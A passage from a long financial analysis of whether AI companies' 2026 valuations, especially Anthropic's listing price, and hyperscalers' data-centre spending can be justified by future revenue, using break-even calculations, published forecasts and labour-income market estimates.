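| Anthropic at $2 trillion, in 2041 | nearly $2 trillion | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| All AI sellers at $5 trillion, in 2036 | $5 trillion | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| All AI sellers at $5 trillion, in 2041 | more than $8 trillion | more than 3.2% | more than 6.1% |

None of these shares is absurd. World labour income would be growing by about $5 trillion a year by 2036, and the AI industry would need revenue equal to one year of that increase. But AI sellers would have to multiply their sales by between 22 and 30 in a decade, from a run-rate of roughly $165 billion to $230 billion. The industry as a whole would have to grow by 36% to 41% a year, and sales that one AI company takes from another would not count towards that growth.

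### Whether revenue can grow that fast

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 31% a year to go from $80 billion to $1.2 trillion in ten years, or 32% a year to reach the $1.3 trillion implied by early December's price. OpenAI would also need 31% a year to go from $50 billion to $750 billion. Sustaining such growth for a decade from such a large base would be difficult, though the rate is modest compared with Anthropic's recent record, with quarterly sales up twelvefold in a year.

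The best precedents fall short of the growth the valuations require. Amazon's sales grew from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022, or 24% a year. Alphabet's grew from $66 billion in 2014 to $350 billion in 2024, or 18% a year. Starting from $81 billion, Anthropic would reach about $680 billion in ten years at Amazon's pace and about $430 billion at Alphabet's. Nvidia has grown much faster, from $61 billion to $216 billion in the two years to January 2026, but that is a much shorter period, and its sales came from the AI boom, whose durability is in doubt.

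A ten-year average, however, may make the task look harder than it is, because a company that grows very fast at first can slow down a lot later. If Anthropic's sales doubled in each of the next two years, they would be running at about $324 billion a year in late 2028. Growth of 19% a year, close to Alphabet's rate in its best decade, would then be enough to reach $1.3 trillion by 2036.

Cape Fear Advisors make the same point by calculating a buyer's return instead of the required revenue. They start from a price of $2 trillion for Anthropic, assume that revenue grows at Alphabet's best ten-year pace after the coming year, and value the company at the end as investors now value Alphabet and Meta. If revenue in the coming year is $193 billion, based on the slowest of the eight growth rates they measured in the prospectus, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. If it is only $82 billion, which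 they get by extending the third quarter's slowdown, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5%, less than the roughly 5% that US government bonds pay. If revenue then grew from $82 billion at the pace of Amazon's best decade, the buyer would still earn only 6.4% to 8.8%. The $82 billion case has become less likely since they wrote, because Anthropic was already selling at a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October.

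Anthropic's forecast lies between the two starting points. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* (Wang, 2026) cites two people familiar with the company's finances, who say it projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. Reaching that from October's run-rate would take growth of about 14% a quarter until the middle of 2028. Sales grew by about 23% between July and October, so growth could slow a good deal further and Anthropic would still meet the forecast.

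Yet the forecast alone would not support the December price. If revenue grew from $195 billion in 2028 at Amazon's best pace for the next eight years, it would reach about $1.07 trillion in 2036. That would justify a valuation of about $1.8 trillion on Damodaran's assumptions. A buyer at $2.2 trillion needs Anthropic to beat its own forecast, grow faster than Amazon did at its best, earn a higher margin or still trade at a high multiple in 2036.

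### A shorter deadline

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies, did a similar calculation with 2030 as the end point. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, examined the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. He used free cash flow in place of profit, meaning the cash left after running costs, tax and spending on equipment. With a 12% cost of capital and 3% growth after 2030, the multiple is 1.03 ÷ 0.09, or 11.4, and Anthropic would need:

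$965 billion × 1.12⁴ ÷ 11.4 = about $133 billion of free cash flow in 2030

Rolfes estimates that Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion. He reckons that a mature Anthropic could keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, so it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. Scaling this up to a valuation of $2.2 trillion gives required revenue of about $790 billion to $1.03 trillion within four years, or ten to thirteen times October's run-rate.

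That looks far worse than Damodaran's $1.2 trillion in ten years, but most of the difference comes from the shorter deadline. Rolfes's method does not count any fast growth at Anthropic after 2030, which he calls conservative for any company still growing quickly by then. A ten-year deadline suits a company with many years of growth ahead, but it relies more on guesses about the distant future.

His three scenarios show how much depends on margins as well as sales:

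| Scenario | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow as a share of revenue | Fair value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $150–200 billion | 15–20% | $180–290 billion |
| Base | $250–350 billion | 30–35% | $550–875 billion |
| Bull | $400–500 billion | 40–45% | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Rolfes's scenarios depend on the share of revenue left after computing costs, and his base case requires 40% to 50%. Anthropic's share fell from 52% in the second quarter to 42% in the third, near the bottom of that range. But in June he said that a revenue run-rate above $65 billion at the time of listing was one of the signs that would make him much more positive, and Anthropic easily exceeded it. Even so, the company's stock market value in early December was above the top of his bull case.

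### The record of revenue forecasts

Forecasters have badly underestimated AI revenue. In January 2026 the investment firm Coatue expected Anthropic to take in $18 billion that year and end it at a run-rate of $30 billion, according to slides described in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026). Anthropic is on course to take in about $54 billion, three times Coatue's revenue forecast. By June, Rolfes expected recognised revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion for the year, which was also too low.

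The writer Benjamin Todd found the same pattern in a wider set of forecasts when he scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July, which agrees with the run-rates of $65 billion and "over $40 billion" given for them that month.

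This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls $1.2 trillion impossible because it is so far above today's sales, but it is weaker evidence that the figure is likely. Anthropic and OpenAI attract attention because they beat expectations, and nobody checks the old forecasts for AI companies that declined. Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and the forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 comes from a company. But Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, after it had told investors to expect at least $10.9 billion.

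Investors have also raised their expectations as Anthropic's results have improved. Coatue projected a valuation of $1.995 trillion for 2030, and the stock market reached it in November 2026. Someone who buys at that price doesn't gain from Anthropic having beaten earlier forecasts, and needs it to beat the newer ones.

### Pricing by comparison

Bankers preparing the listing used a quicker method. They took companies that seemed similar, divided each one's value by its revenue, and applied a multiple in that range to the new company's sales. Wang reports that the comparison companies included Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, both at 41.6 times. For Anthropic, bankers and investors looked ahead to 2028, because current sales, and even more so current profits, were a poor guide to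 the value of a business growing so quickly.

At $2.2 trillion, Anthropic is worth about 41 times its likely 2026 revenue and about 11 times its forecast for 2028. It looks reasonably priced next to Palantir, at 53 times revenue, but multiples this high assume rapid growth. In Damodaran's case, each dollar of valuation requires 60 cents of revenue in ten years, so a company priced at 41.6 times its revenue has to increase that revenue 25-fold over the decade. Palantir would need a 32-fold increase, although it and Cloudflare have more room to grow because their sales are only a small fraction of Anthropic's. If investors have overpaid for all three comparison companies, a valuation of Anthropic based on them will also be too high.

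Cape Fear Advisors estimated how much of a company's price at listing was payment for future growth. It valued the company's existing sales at the multiples for Alphabet and Meta, and attributed the rest of the price to growth. By this measure, future growth accounted for 71% to 77% of a $2 trillion price for Anthropic, compared with 56% to 65% of Facebook's price in 2012 and at most 19% of Google's in 2004. Facebook's buyers paid about $50 billion for growth, while Anthropic's would have paid at least $1.4 trillion.

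Calculations based on profit can also mislead if they ignore how long the profit takes to arrive. Finshots' *Is Anthropic overvalued?* notes that companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large firms, trade at 25 to 34 times their yearly profit, so a $2 trillion company should earn about $59 billion to $79 billion a year. That would be right if Anthropic earned the money now, but if the profit takes ten years to arrive, investors need 2.6 times as much, or roughly $150 billion to $210 billion a year, even at the same generous multiples.

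The same problem affects the calculator that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni built for *Etzioni on AI* (2026), which multiplies revenue in 2028 by a profit margin and a profit multiple. With $195 billion of revenue and a 30% margin, a valuation of $2.2 trillion requires a multiple of about 38. For investors to earn 10% a year over two years, the multiple must be about 45, so buyers in 2028 would still have to pay for a great deal of growth.

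### Replies from optimists and sceptics

Optimists say that the comparison with past technology companies is wrong. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) argues that a conventional software company could never outgrow the roughly $1 trillion a year that the world spends on software. Anthropic, it argues, can draw on the much larger sum spent on labour, because AI models do work that firms used to pay lawyers and analysts for. This answers the objection that $1.2 trillion exceeds the whole software market, but it doesn't establish how much of the money now spent on wages would go to AI sellers, or at what margin.

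In June, optimists could also cite revenue more than doubling every quarter, as The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) did when it considered a $1 trillion price. That argument is much weaker now, because growth fell to 47% in the third quarter. The price has roughly doubled since June.

A better argument for the high price is that a valuation averages over possible futures, so a small chance of enormous revenue can support a price that the most likely outcome would not. On Damodaran's August assumptions, $10 trillion of revenue in 2036 would make Anthropic worth $16.7 trillion today, so a one-in-twenty chance of it would add more than $800 billion to a fair price. That revenue would be about 5% of world GDP and a tenth of labour income, all going to a single company. Investors who think this possible can reasonably pay more than $2 trillion, but the price is much harder to justify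 if they rule it out. If the only outcomes were Damodaran's best and worst cases, $1.5 trillion and $200 billion of revenue, the best case would need a probability of about 86% to justify a price of $2.2 trillion.

The research firm New Constructs gives the most pessimistic estimate. In Dina's *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (2026), it says that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035, and that Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion. Twice Nvidia's last reported profit is $240 billion, compared with $360 billion in Damodaran's case, so New Constructs and Damodaran roughly agree on how much profit is needed but differ on the chance of earning it. *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports an analyst's view that the company could be overvalued by as much as 93%. This is almost certainly the same estimate rather than a second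 opinion, because $144 billion is 93% below $2 trillion.

A value of $144 billion is hard to defend as a central estimate. Anthropic's cash would account for $132 billion of it, leaving only about $12 billion for the business itself. That could happen if sales stalled and the company still had to pay for all the computing it has ordered. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) lists ways sales might stall: finance chiefs may doubt that AI pays for itself, customers may move to open-weight models, or rivals may start a price war. These risks are serious, but a fair price has to reflect good outcomes as well as bad ones.

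Ludovic Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, rejects the whole exercise. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics" and that nobody can forecast the AI industry five years ahead, let alone twenty. His objection is strong against a single figure such as $1.48 trillion, but weaker against a break-even calculation, which works out what a buyer at a given price must believe and leaves the forecast to the reader. Even that calculation requires a margin and a profit multiple for a company that in 2036 will sell products that don't exist today, and neither can be worked out from past accounts.

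## How much revenue the spending on data centres requires

Another kind of calculation starts from companies' spending on data centres instead of their share prices, and works out how much customers must pay for that spending to earn a reasonable return. Companies report their spending every quarter, so this starting point is more reliable than a forecast of profits in 2036. The main uncertainty is how long an AI chip stays worth using.

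### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent just over $210 billion on long-term assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
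| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. *AI’s next act doesn’t have to choose* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026) cites analysts' forecasts from August that the same four companies plus Oracle will spend $791 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

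Not all of this money goes on AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter spending. But the totals also leave out many other companies building data centres. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers worldwide to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026).

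The four companies can no longer easily pay for this out of their own income. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that their combined free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and that Amazon's fell to minus $42.4 billion. According to Estrada (2026) in *What bubble?*, JPMorgan expects $5.5 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide through 2030 and $4.1 trillion of debt to finance the building.

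### A worked example for $1 trillion

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres in one year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, so $1 trillion buys about 24 gigawatts of capacity. Roughly two thirds of the cost is for chips and other computing equipment, and the rest is for buildings and power supply.

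The owners want their money back with a return of 10% a year. As with a mortgage, equal yearly payments can cover both:

yearly payment = spending × return ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + return)ⁿ)

Here n is the number of years the asset lasts. For $667 billion of equipment, the annual payment is $268 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $153 billion if it lasts six. The table ignores tax and assumes that buildings last twenty years and that running costs are $40 billion a year, including about $17 billion for electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

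| Billions of dollars a year | Chips last three years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other equipment | 268 | 153 |
| Buildings and power supply | 39 | 39 |
| Running costs | 40 | 40 |
| Revenue the data-centre owners need | 347 | 232 |
| Revenue needed from final customers | about 690 | about 460 |

The last row is double the one above it because the owners mostly rent computing to model companies, which have other costs. Anthropic spends roughly half its revenue on computing, so doubling is a reasonable assumption.

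Doubling the life of the chips cuts the required revenue by a third. The required return matters much less than it does in a valuation, because the money comes back sooner. Raising the required return from 10% to 12% adds only about $30 billion a year to the six-year figure.

These figures cover a single year's spending. If companies spent $1 trillion every year from 2027 and chips lasted six years, six years' worth of equipment would be in use by 2032. Final customers would then have to pay about $2.8 trillion a year. That would be 1.7% of world GDP and 3.3% of world labour income in 2032, if both grow at 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

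### How long chips last

Alphabet generally depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years, and data centres over seven to forty. The venture investor Tunguz found that most large cloud companies depreciated AI infrastructure over five years. These periods are accounting choices, and the chips may stop being profitable sooner.

Competition from newer chips is the main threat. *AI's $600B Question*, written in June 2024 by Sequoia Capital partner David Cahn, gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which offered 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more, halving the price of a given amount of computing. If chips are plentiful, owners of the older model must cut their rental prices to compete. In the six-year example, rents could fall by more than 80% and still cover running costs, so the owners would keep old chips switched on but would not get their investment back.

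Gupta and Roberts report that older cloud contracts have so far been renewing at higher prices, which is hard to reconcile with chips becoming worthless after three years. But those prices come from a shortage, so they are weak evidence of what a chip bought in 2026 will earn in 2031, after companies have installed trillions of dollars' worth of newer ones.

### The published estimates

Cahn's first version of this calculation, in September 2023, gave $200 billion, and his 2024 version gave $600 billion. The later version starts with Nvidia's yearly revenue, which must have been about $150 billion to produce that result. Cahn doubles it because chips are about half the cost of a data centre, then doubles it again so that whoever rents the computing power can earn a 50% gross margin.

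That is the revenue one year's spending must bring in over its whole life, not in a single year. It includes no explicit return to investors for the time they wait. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) uses the same method to estimate $1.5 trillion for 2026 and about $3 trillion for all spending since ChatGPT appeared. Cahn warns that calculations based on Nvidia's sales will increasingly be too low, because they leave out other companies' chips and the rising price of memory.

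The consulting firm Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) concluded that $500 billion of capital spending a year would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030, because cloud companies can sustain about $1 of capital spending for every $4 of revenue. Even if companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, revenue would fall $800 billion short.

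A year later Bain raised its estimate of the required revenue to $6 trillion a year by 2031, with spending of up to $1.5 trillion a year, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). The ratio of revenue to spending is still four to one. On the growth assumptions above, $6 trillion would be 3.9% of world GDP and 7.5% of labour income in 2031. McGeever (2026), in *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*, reports that Bain can identify uses worth only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The rest would have to come from new products such as robots and autonomous systems.

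Bain's ratio implies that $1 trillion of yearly spending requires $4 trillion of revenue, while in the worked example it eventually requires $2.8 trillion. Part of the difference is probably because Bain's ratio comes from firms that also pay for programmers, sales staff and much else. The ratio also doesn't account for how long chips last.

JPMorgan's estimate from November 2025 is much lower. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized?* repeats the estimate that a 10% return on "current AI investments" could require $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. In the worked example, that revenue would pay for between $0.9 trillion and $1.4 trillion of data centres. It would not pay for the $5 trillion programme mentioned on the same page, since a 10% return on that sum is $500 billion a year before the costs of replacing chips and buying electricity.

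Ed Zitron argued in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At in May 2026 that the large cloud companies need at least $3 trillion of AI revenue to break even and $6 trillion for the spending to be worthwhile. He counts $2.5 trillion of spending, made up of more than $800 billion over three years plus about $700 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Zitron gives no deadline or required return, but his revenue totals are reasonable. For the same spending, the worked example requires $5.2 trillion from final customers over three years, or $7 trillion over six. His pessimism about margins now looks less reasonable. He thought Anthropic would probably lose $300 billion or more on the way to $100 billion of annual revenue, but its operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $1.3 billion.

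Three estimates from the autumn of 2026 cover spending into the 2030s:

| Estimate | Spending covered | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | about $5 trillion worldwide through 2030 | $1.35 trillion a year |
| Gartner, reported by Hong | $7.5 trillion worldwide, 2025–2030 | $8.5 trillion in total by the end of 2030 |
| Columbia Business School model, reported in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) | nearly $9 trillion in the United States, 2025–2032 | $3.55 trillion a year once mature |

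The Columbia figure is about $19 billion a year for each gigawatt, the same as in the worked example with six-year chips. Tunguz's figure is 27 cents a year for each dollar spent, which is much closer to what the data-centre owners need in that example (23 cents) than to what final customers must pay (46 cents). Published estimates may therefore differ partly because some count the data-centre owners' revenue and others count what final customers pay.

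Gartner expects data centres to bring in at most $3.6 trillion by the end of 2030, which is $4.9 trillion less than they would need for a 12% return. That deadline is harsh, because a data centre that opens in 2030 will have earned almost nothing by then. But Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032. It also warns that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030.

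### Which estimates revenue has overtaken

AI sales have caught up with the oldest and smallest estimates of the revenue required. The industry's run-rate of roughly $165 billion to $230 billion in early autumn 2026 is about equal to Cahn's original estimate of $200 billion. It is also close to an earlier estimate by Tunguz, made when AI revenue was $35 billion, that $431 billion of spending required $180 billion a year if chips lasted five years. If chips lasted three years, the requirement was $276 billion a year, which the industry has probably not reached.

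The AI industry's revenue is still below JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion. If the whole industry grew by 23% a quarter, as Anthropic recently did, it would reach that figure in the first half of 2028. Bain's figure of $2 trillion is about nine to twelve times present sales, and its figure of $6 trillion is at least 26 times present sales.

Spending has grown too, so meeting an old requirement doesn't mean that revenue will cover the cost of today's data centres. But Cahn's requirement has fallen relative to AI companies' revenue, from about 175 times OpenAI's yearly revenue in June 2024, when OpenAI had most of the market, to about 11 times the combined run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. Cahn says AI coding has made it clearer how data centres could be paid for, though he thinks it will take another advance of that size for revenue to cover the spending.

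### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the demand for data centres comes from companies that the data-centre owners finance. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model company, which spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and sees a reason to build more, although no outside customer has paid anything. If outside customers never arrive, the cloud company loses its investment and is left with idle computers.

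By Zitron's count in May, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had put $54 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, and Google and Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $50 billion more if it met certain conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic also accounted for more than half of the cloud companies' backlogs of contracted future sales.

Suppliers can also support a customer through guarantees, without buying shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes nearly $50 billion of debt for Google-designed chips and data centres that Anthropic will use. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will back much of the chip financing if Anthropic stops paying. Google similarly backs loans to build the data centres in case their operator, Fluidstack, stops paying. Epoch AI treats the deals as a good test of whether investors will lend against future AI revenue, but the guarantees weaken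 that test because the lenders are relying partly on Broadcom and Google.

The bond investor PIMCO calls this kind of demand "induced" and argues that it can sustain momentum only for a time. The cloud companies reply that they have more customers than they can serve. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48% in the third quarter, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled.

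Circular finance seems to explain little of Anthropic's current demand, because its accounts show that customers' payments were covering its day-to-day cash costs, including computing. Full data centres are weaker evidence, since they show that customers want the computing at today's prices but not where the customers got the money. Suppliers' investments are also small beside the backlogs, which Gupta and Roberts put at nearly $1.7 trillion in August. Even with the conditional $50 billion, the investments would cover only about 6% of that. The larger risk is that the model companies have promised future payments that their sales can't yet support.

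A shortage can also end quickly. In 2024 Cahn wrote that the chip shortage had subsided and that stockpiles were growing, yet two years later computing power was scarce again. This new shortage could end just as the data centres ordered in 2026 open.

### Why this test and the valuation test can disagree

Spending on data centres can pay for itself even if the company's shares are overpriced. If a company builds data centres for $100 billion and earns $10 billion a year from them after replacing worn-out chips, it makes a 10% return. But if investors value the company at $300 billion, it must earn $30 billion a year to give them the same return.

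The opposite can happen too, because the companies that own data centres are often not the ones that sell the models. If owners build too much, rents fall and they lose money, while model companies get cheaper computing. Halving Anthropic's computing costs would have added 29 percentage points to its third-quarter operating margin. But its long-term commitments would delay much of that saving, and rivals with the same cheap computing might force it to cut prices.

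Chips must earn back their cost within three to six years, whereas *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* gives AI sellers ten or fifteen years to justify their valuations. Its calculation requires $5 trillion of revenue in 2036, less than the $6 trillion that Bain's requires in 2031. Adding the two amounts would count the same customer payments twice.

Bain's figure is higher largely because it assumes that spending will keep rising, to as much as $1.5 trillion a year. If AI sales disappoint, companies can build less and will then need less revenue, whereas shareholders who have already paid a high price can't reduce it. But companies are becoming less free to cut back. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

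## Market-size estimates based on the world's wages

AI sellers need trillions of dollars of revenue a year by the 2030s, whether the calculation starts from share prices or data-centre spending. That is more than the world spends on software, so optimists compare it with the roughly $63 trillion a year paid for human work.

Trefis notes that software spending is limited by IT budgets and the number of employees who need the software. Suppose a firm employs ten accountants at $80,000 each and spends $1,000 a year on software for each. A company that sells a better accounting package is competing for $10,000. If an AI model can do the accounts itself, its seller is competing for the $800,000 of salaries. A tenth of that would be $80,000, eight times the software budget.

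### The $30 trillion and $28.5 trillion claims

Companies preparing to list their shares often estimate a *total addressable market*, the yearly revenue available if every possible customer bought. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its market exceeded $30 trillion. Anthropic had not published the figure at the time. According to Nolan, the company was counting all the work that AI models could do, instead of starting from a category such as business software.

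That is a quarter of world GDP and about 48% of world labour income. To collect it, AI sellers would need their AI to do nearly half of the world's paid work, and would have to charge what people now earn for it. But employers have little reason to switch to AI at the same price as staff unless it is better or faster.

SpaceX had made a similar claim in its own filing in May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, it put its market at $28.5 trillion, with $26.5 trillion from AI and $2 trillion from rockets, satellite internet and everything else. The AI part equals 42% of world labour income, so it presumably consists mostly of work that people do now. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran cites a figure of $22 trillion for xAI, which he attributes to bankers and calls "more hallucination than estimate".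 The AI part matters a great deal to SpaceX's price. In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, Damodaran said the company's older markets were not big enough to sustain a trillion-dollar company.

For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. Anthropic's own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 is less than 1% of the $30 trillion market it was reportedly claiming. Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC told Nolan that professional investors would treat that figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts, but that small investors might take it at face value.

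When the ride-hailing company Uber listed in 2019, it cited a market of $6 trillion, the value of all the miles people travel by private car and public transport. Its revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, or 0.7% of that. Revenue leaves out most of what drivers and restaurants receive, but customers' total payments were still only about $163 billion, or 2.7% of the claimed market. Those payments included food delivery and freight, which the $6 trillion did not.

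Uber's shares had still roughly doubled from their offer price by 2025. The listing had valued the company at around $80 billion, which it could justify by winning a tiny part of the $6 trillion market. Anthropic has less room for error. To justify its share price in early December, it needs about $1.3 trillion of revenue in 2036, more than 4% of its reported market. It has ten years to reach that figure, twice as long as Uber had in this comparison, but it must win a larger share than Uber did on either measure.

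### Damodaran's range

Damodaran instead starts with company spending. His August 2026 post, as summarised by Roger Montgomery, sets an outer limit of about $65 trillion, the operating costs of all listed companies worldwide in 2025. This total is close to world labour income only by coincidence. It includes materials and rent and, like any sum across companies, counts some money twice. It also excludes governments, unlisted firms and the self-employed, so it is not a strict ceiling on what AI sellers could earn.

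AI can't replace rubber or wheat, so most of the possible revenue lies in the part of these costs that pays for work. Damodaran narrows it further with four considerations:

- **Tool or replacement.** Companies spend only a small fraction of an employee's pay on tools, but might spend much more on something that replaces the employee.
- **Income.** The most capable AI products are expensive to provide and are aimed at well-paid office workers, who receive about half of all US pay.
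- **Industry.** Software development and financial services can adopt AI quickly, but they account for less than 20% of operating costs worldwide. Utilities and heavy industry have less work that AI can do.
- **Region.** Most of the demand will come from the United States, Europe and China.

Estimates of AI's market size based on wages can differ several-fold depending on whether AI assists workers or replaces some of their work. Damodaran puts US employee compensation at about $13 trillion, probably counting only wages and salaries. Half of it, $6.5 trillion, goes to well-paid workers. If employers bought each of these workers AI tools costing 5% of their pay, sellers would take in $325 billion a year. If AI instead replaced a third of their work at half the cost, sellers would take in about $1.1 trillion.

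Damodaran's estimates of the worldwide AI market run from under $1 trillion, if AI provides only basic tools in a few industries, to over $10 trillion, if it broadly replaces workers. The $5 trillion he calculates all AI sellers would need after ten years falls in the middle of this range. His estimates are therefore good evidence against a market of $22 trillion or $30 trillion, but they don't show whether AI companies are overpriced, and he doesn't claim they do.

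### An estimate in four steps

A market-size estimate is easier to argue with if each assumption is a separate number:

AI revenue = labour income × share of work AI can do × share of that work actually handed over × price-to-wage ratio

The *price-to-wage ratio* is what AI charges for a task divided by the wage cost of a person doing it. If a person costs $100 for a task and AI does it for $20, the ratio is 20%. Here is an illustration with labour income rounded to $60 trillion:

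- AI can do 40% of the work, for which people now receive $24 trillion.
- Employers hand over a quarter of that, or $6 trillion of work.
- They pay AI sellers 20% of the old wage cost, or $1.2 trillion a year.

That is 2% of labour income, for all AI sellers together. The next table changes one input at a time and then all three.

| Input, with its value in the illustration | Low value | AI revenue | High value | AI revenue |
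|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do (40%) | 15% | $0.45 trillion | 56% | $1.7 trillion |
| Share handed over (25%) | 10% | $0.48 trillion | 60% | $2.9 trillion |
| Price-to-wage ratio (20%) | 5% | $0.3 trillion | 50% | $3.0 trillion |
| All three together | as above | $0.045 trillion | as above | $10.1 trillion |

The lowest result, $45 billion, is already out of date, because AI sales were running at about four to five times that rate in early autumn 2026. The highest, which is close to the top of Damodaran's range, requires AI to do a third of the world's paid work at half of today's wages.

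The values for the first input come from research on "exposure", meaning how much work AI could affect. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could make about 15% of US work tasks significantly faster without loss of quality. Including software built on such models raised the share to between 47% and 56%. Also in 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that almost 40% of the world's jobs were exposed, counting both jobs where AI would help people and jobs where it might replace them.

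None of these estimates is quite the right input for the formula. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, so a person may still do half the work. Counting such tasks in full makes the estimates too high. The studies also predate today's AI agents and don't give more weight to tasks in better-paid jobs, which makes the estimates too low. The 40% in the illustration is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by half in either direction.

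Less research has been done on how much work employers would actually hand over to AI. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg and colleagues at MIT studied tasks that depend on computer vision, such as checking products for defects. They found that, at the costs of the time, automation would have been worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for such tasks. That is close to the quarter assumed above, but the study covered a different kind of AI, and costs have fallen since.

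Political resistance could also slow the replacement of workers. In his slides, Damodaran points out that the scenarios with the most AI revenue also have the heaviest losses of well-paid jobs. He expects workers to push for rules that keep people in jobs or make employers go on paying those they replace. If a firm replaces a $100,000 employee with AI costing $20,000 a year and must pay the employee for one more year, it needs 15 months of savings to recover that payment. Such a rule would delay replacement more than prevent it, but a longer payment or a ban could keep the work with people for much longer.

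Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects faster change, forecasting that AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* describes this warning as a terrific sales pitch for a company about to list its shares. The implied market is smaller than the forecast may suggest, because junior staff are paid less than their seniors. If entry-level white-collar jobs accounted for a tenth of world labour income and AI replaced half of them at 20% of the wage, sellers would receive $600 billion a year, less than half of what Anthropic alone needs in 2036.

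### How much AI charges compared with a wage

The price-to-wage ratio has an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it. An AI model can do it with $5 of computing, but someone must then spend $15 worth of time checking the result. The employer saves money at any AI price below $85, and the seller covers its computing costs at any price above $5. The price within that range depends mainly on how many sellers offer something equally good.

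Anthropic's prospectus gives some indication of current prices. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than $900 a year, or less than 1% of a $90,000 salary. The price-to-wage ratio depends on how much of the employee's work Claude does. If Claude does 5% of the work, worth $4,500, the ratio is less than 20%. If it does 20%, worth $18,000, the ratio is less than 5%.

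AI sellers would need about 1.3 billion users paying $900 each, more than a third of the world's workers, to reach $1.2 trillion a year. They could also reach it with fewer users by selling more to each. If all the revenue came from office workers who receive half of world labour income, employers would have to spend an average of 4% of those workers' pay on AI. For the employee on $90,000, that is $3,600 a year, at least four times the present average for non-coding users. Programmers may already be well above it, since they can give AI agents long jobs that are billed by use.

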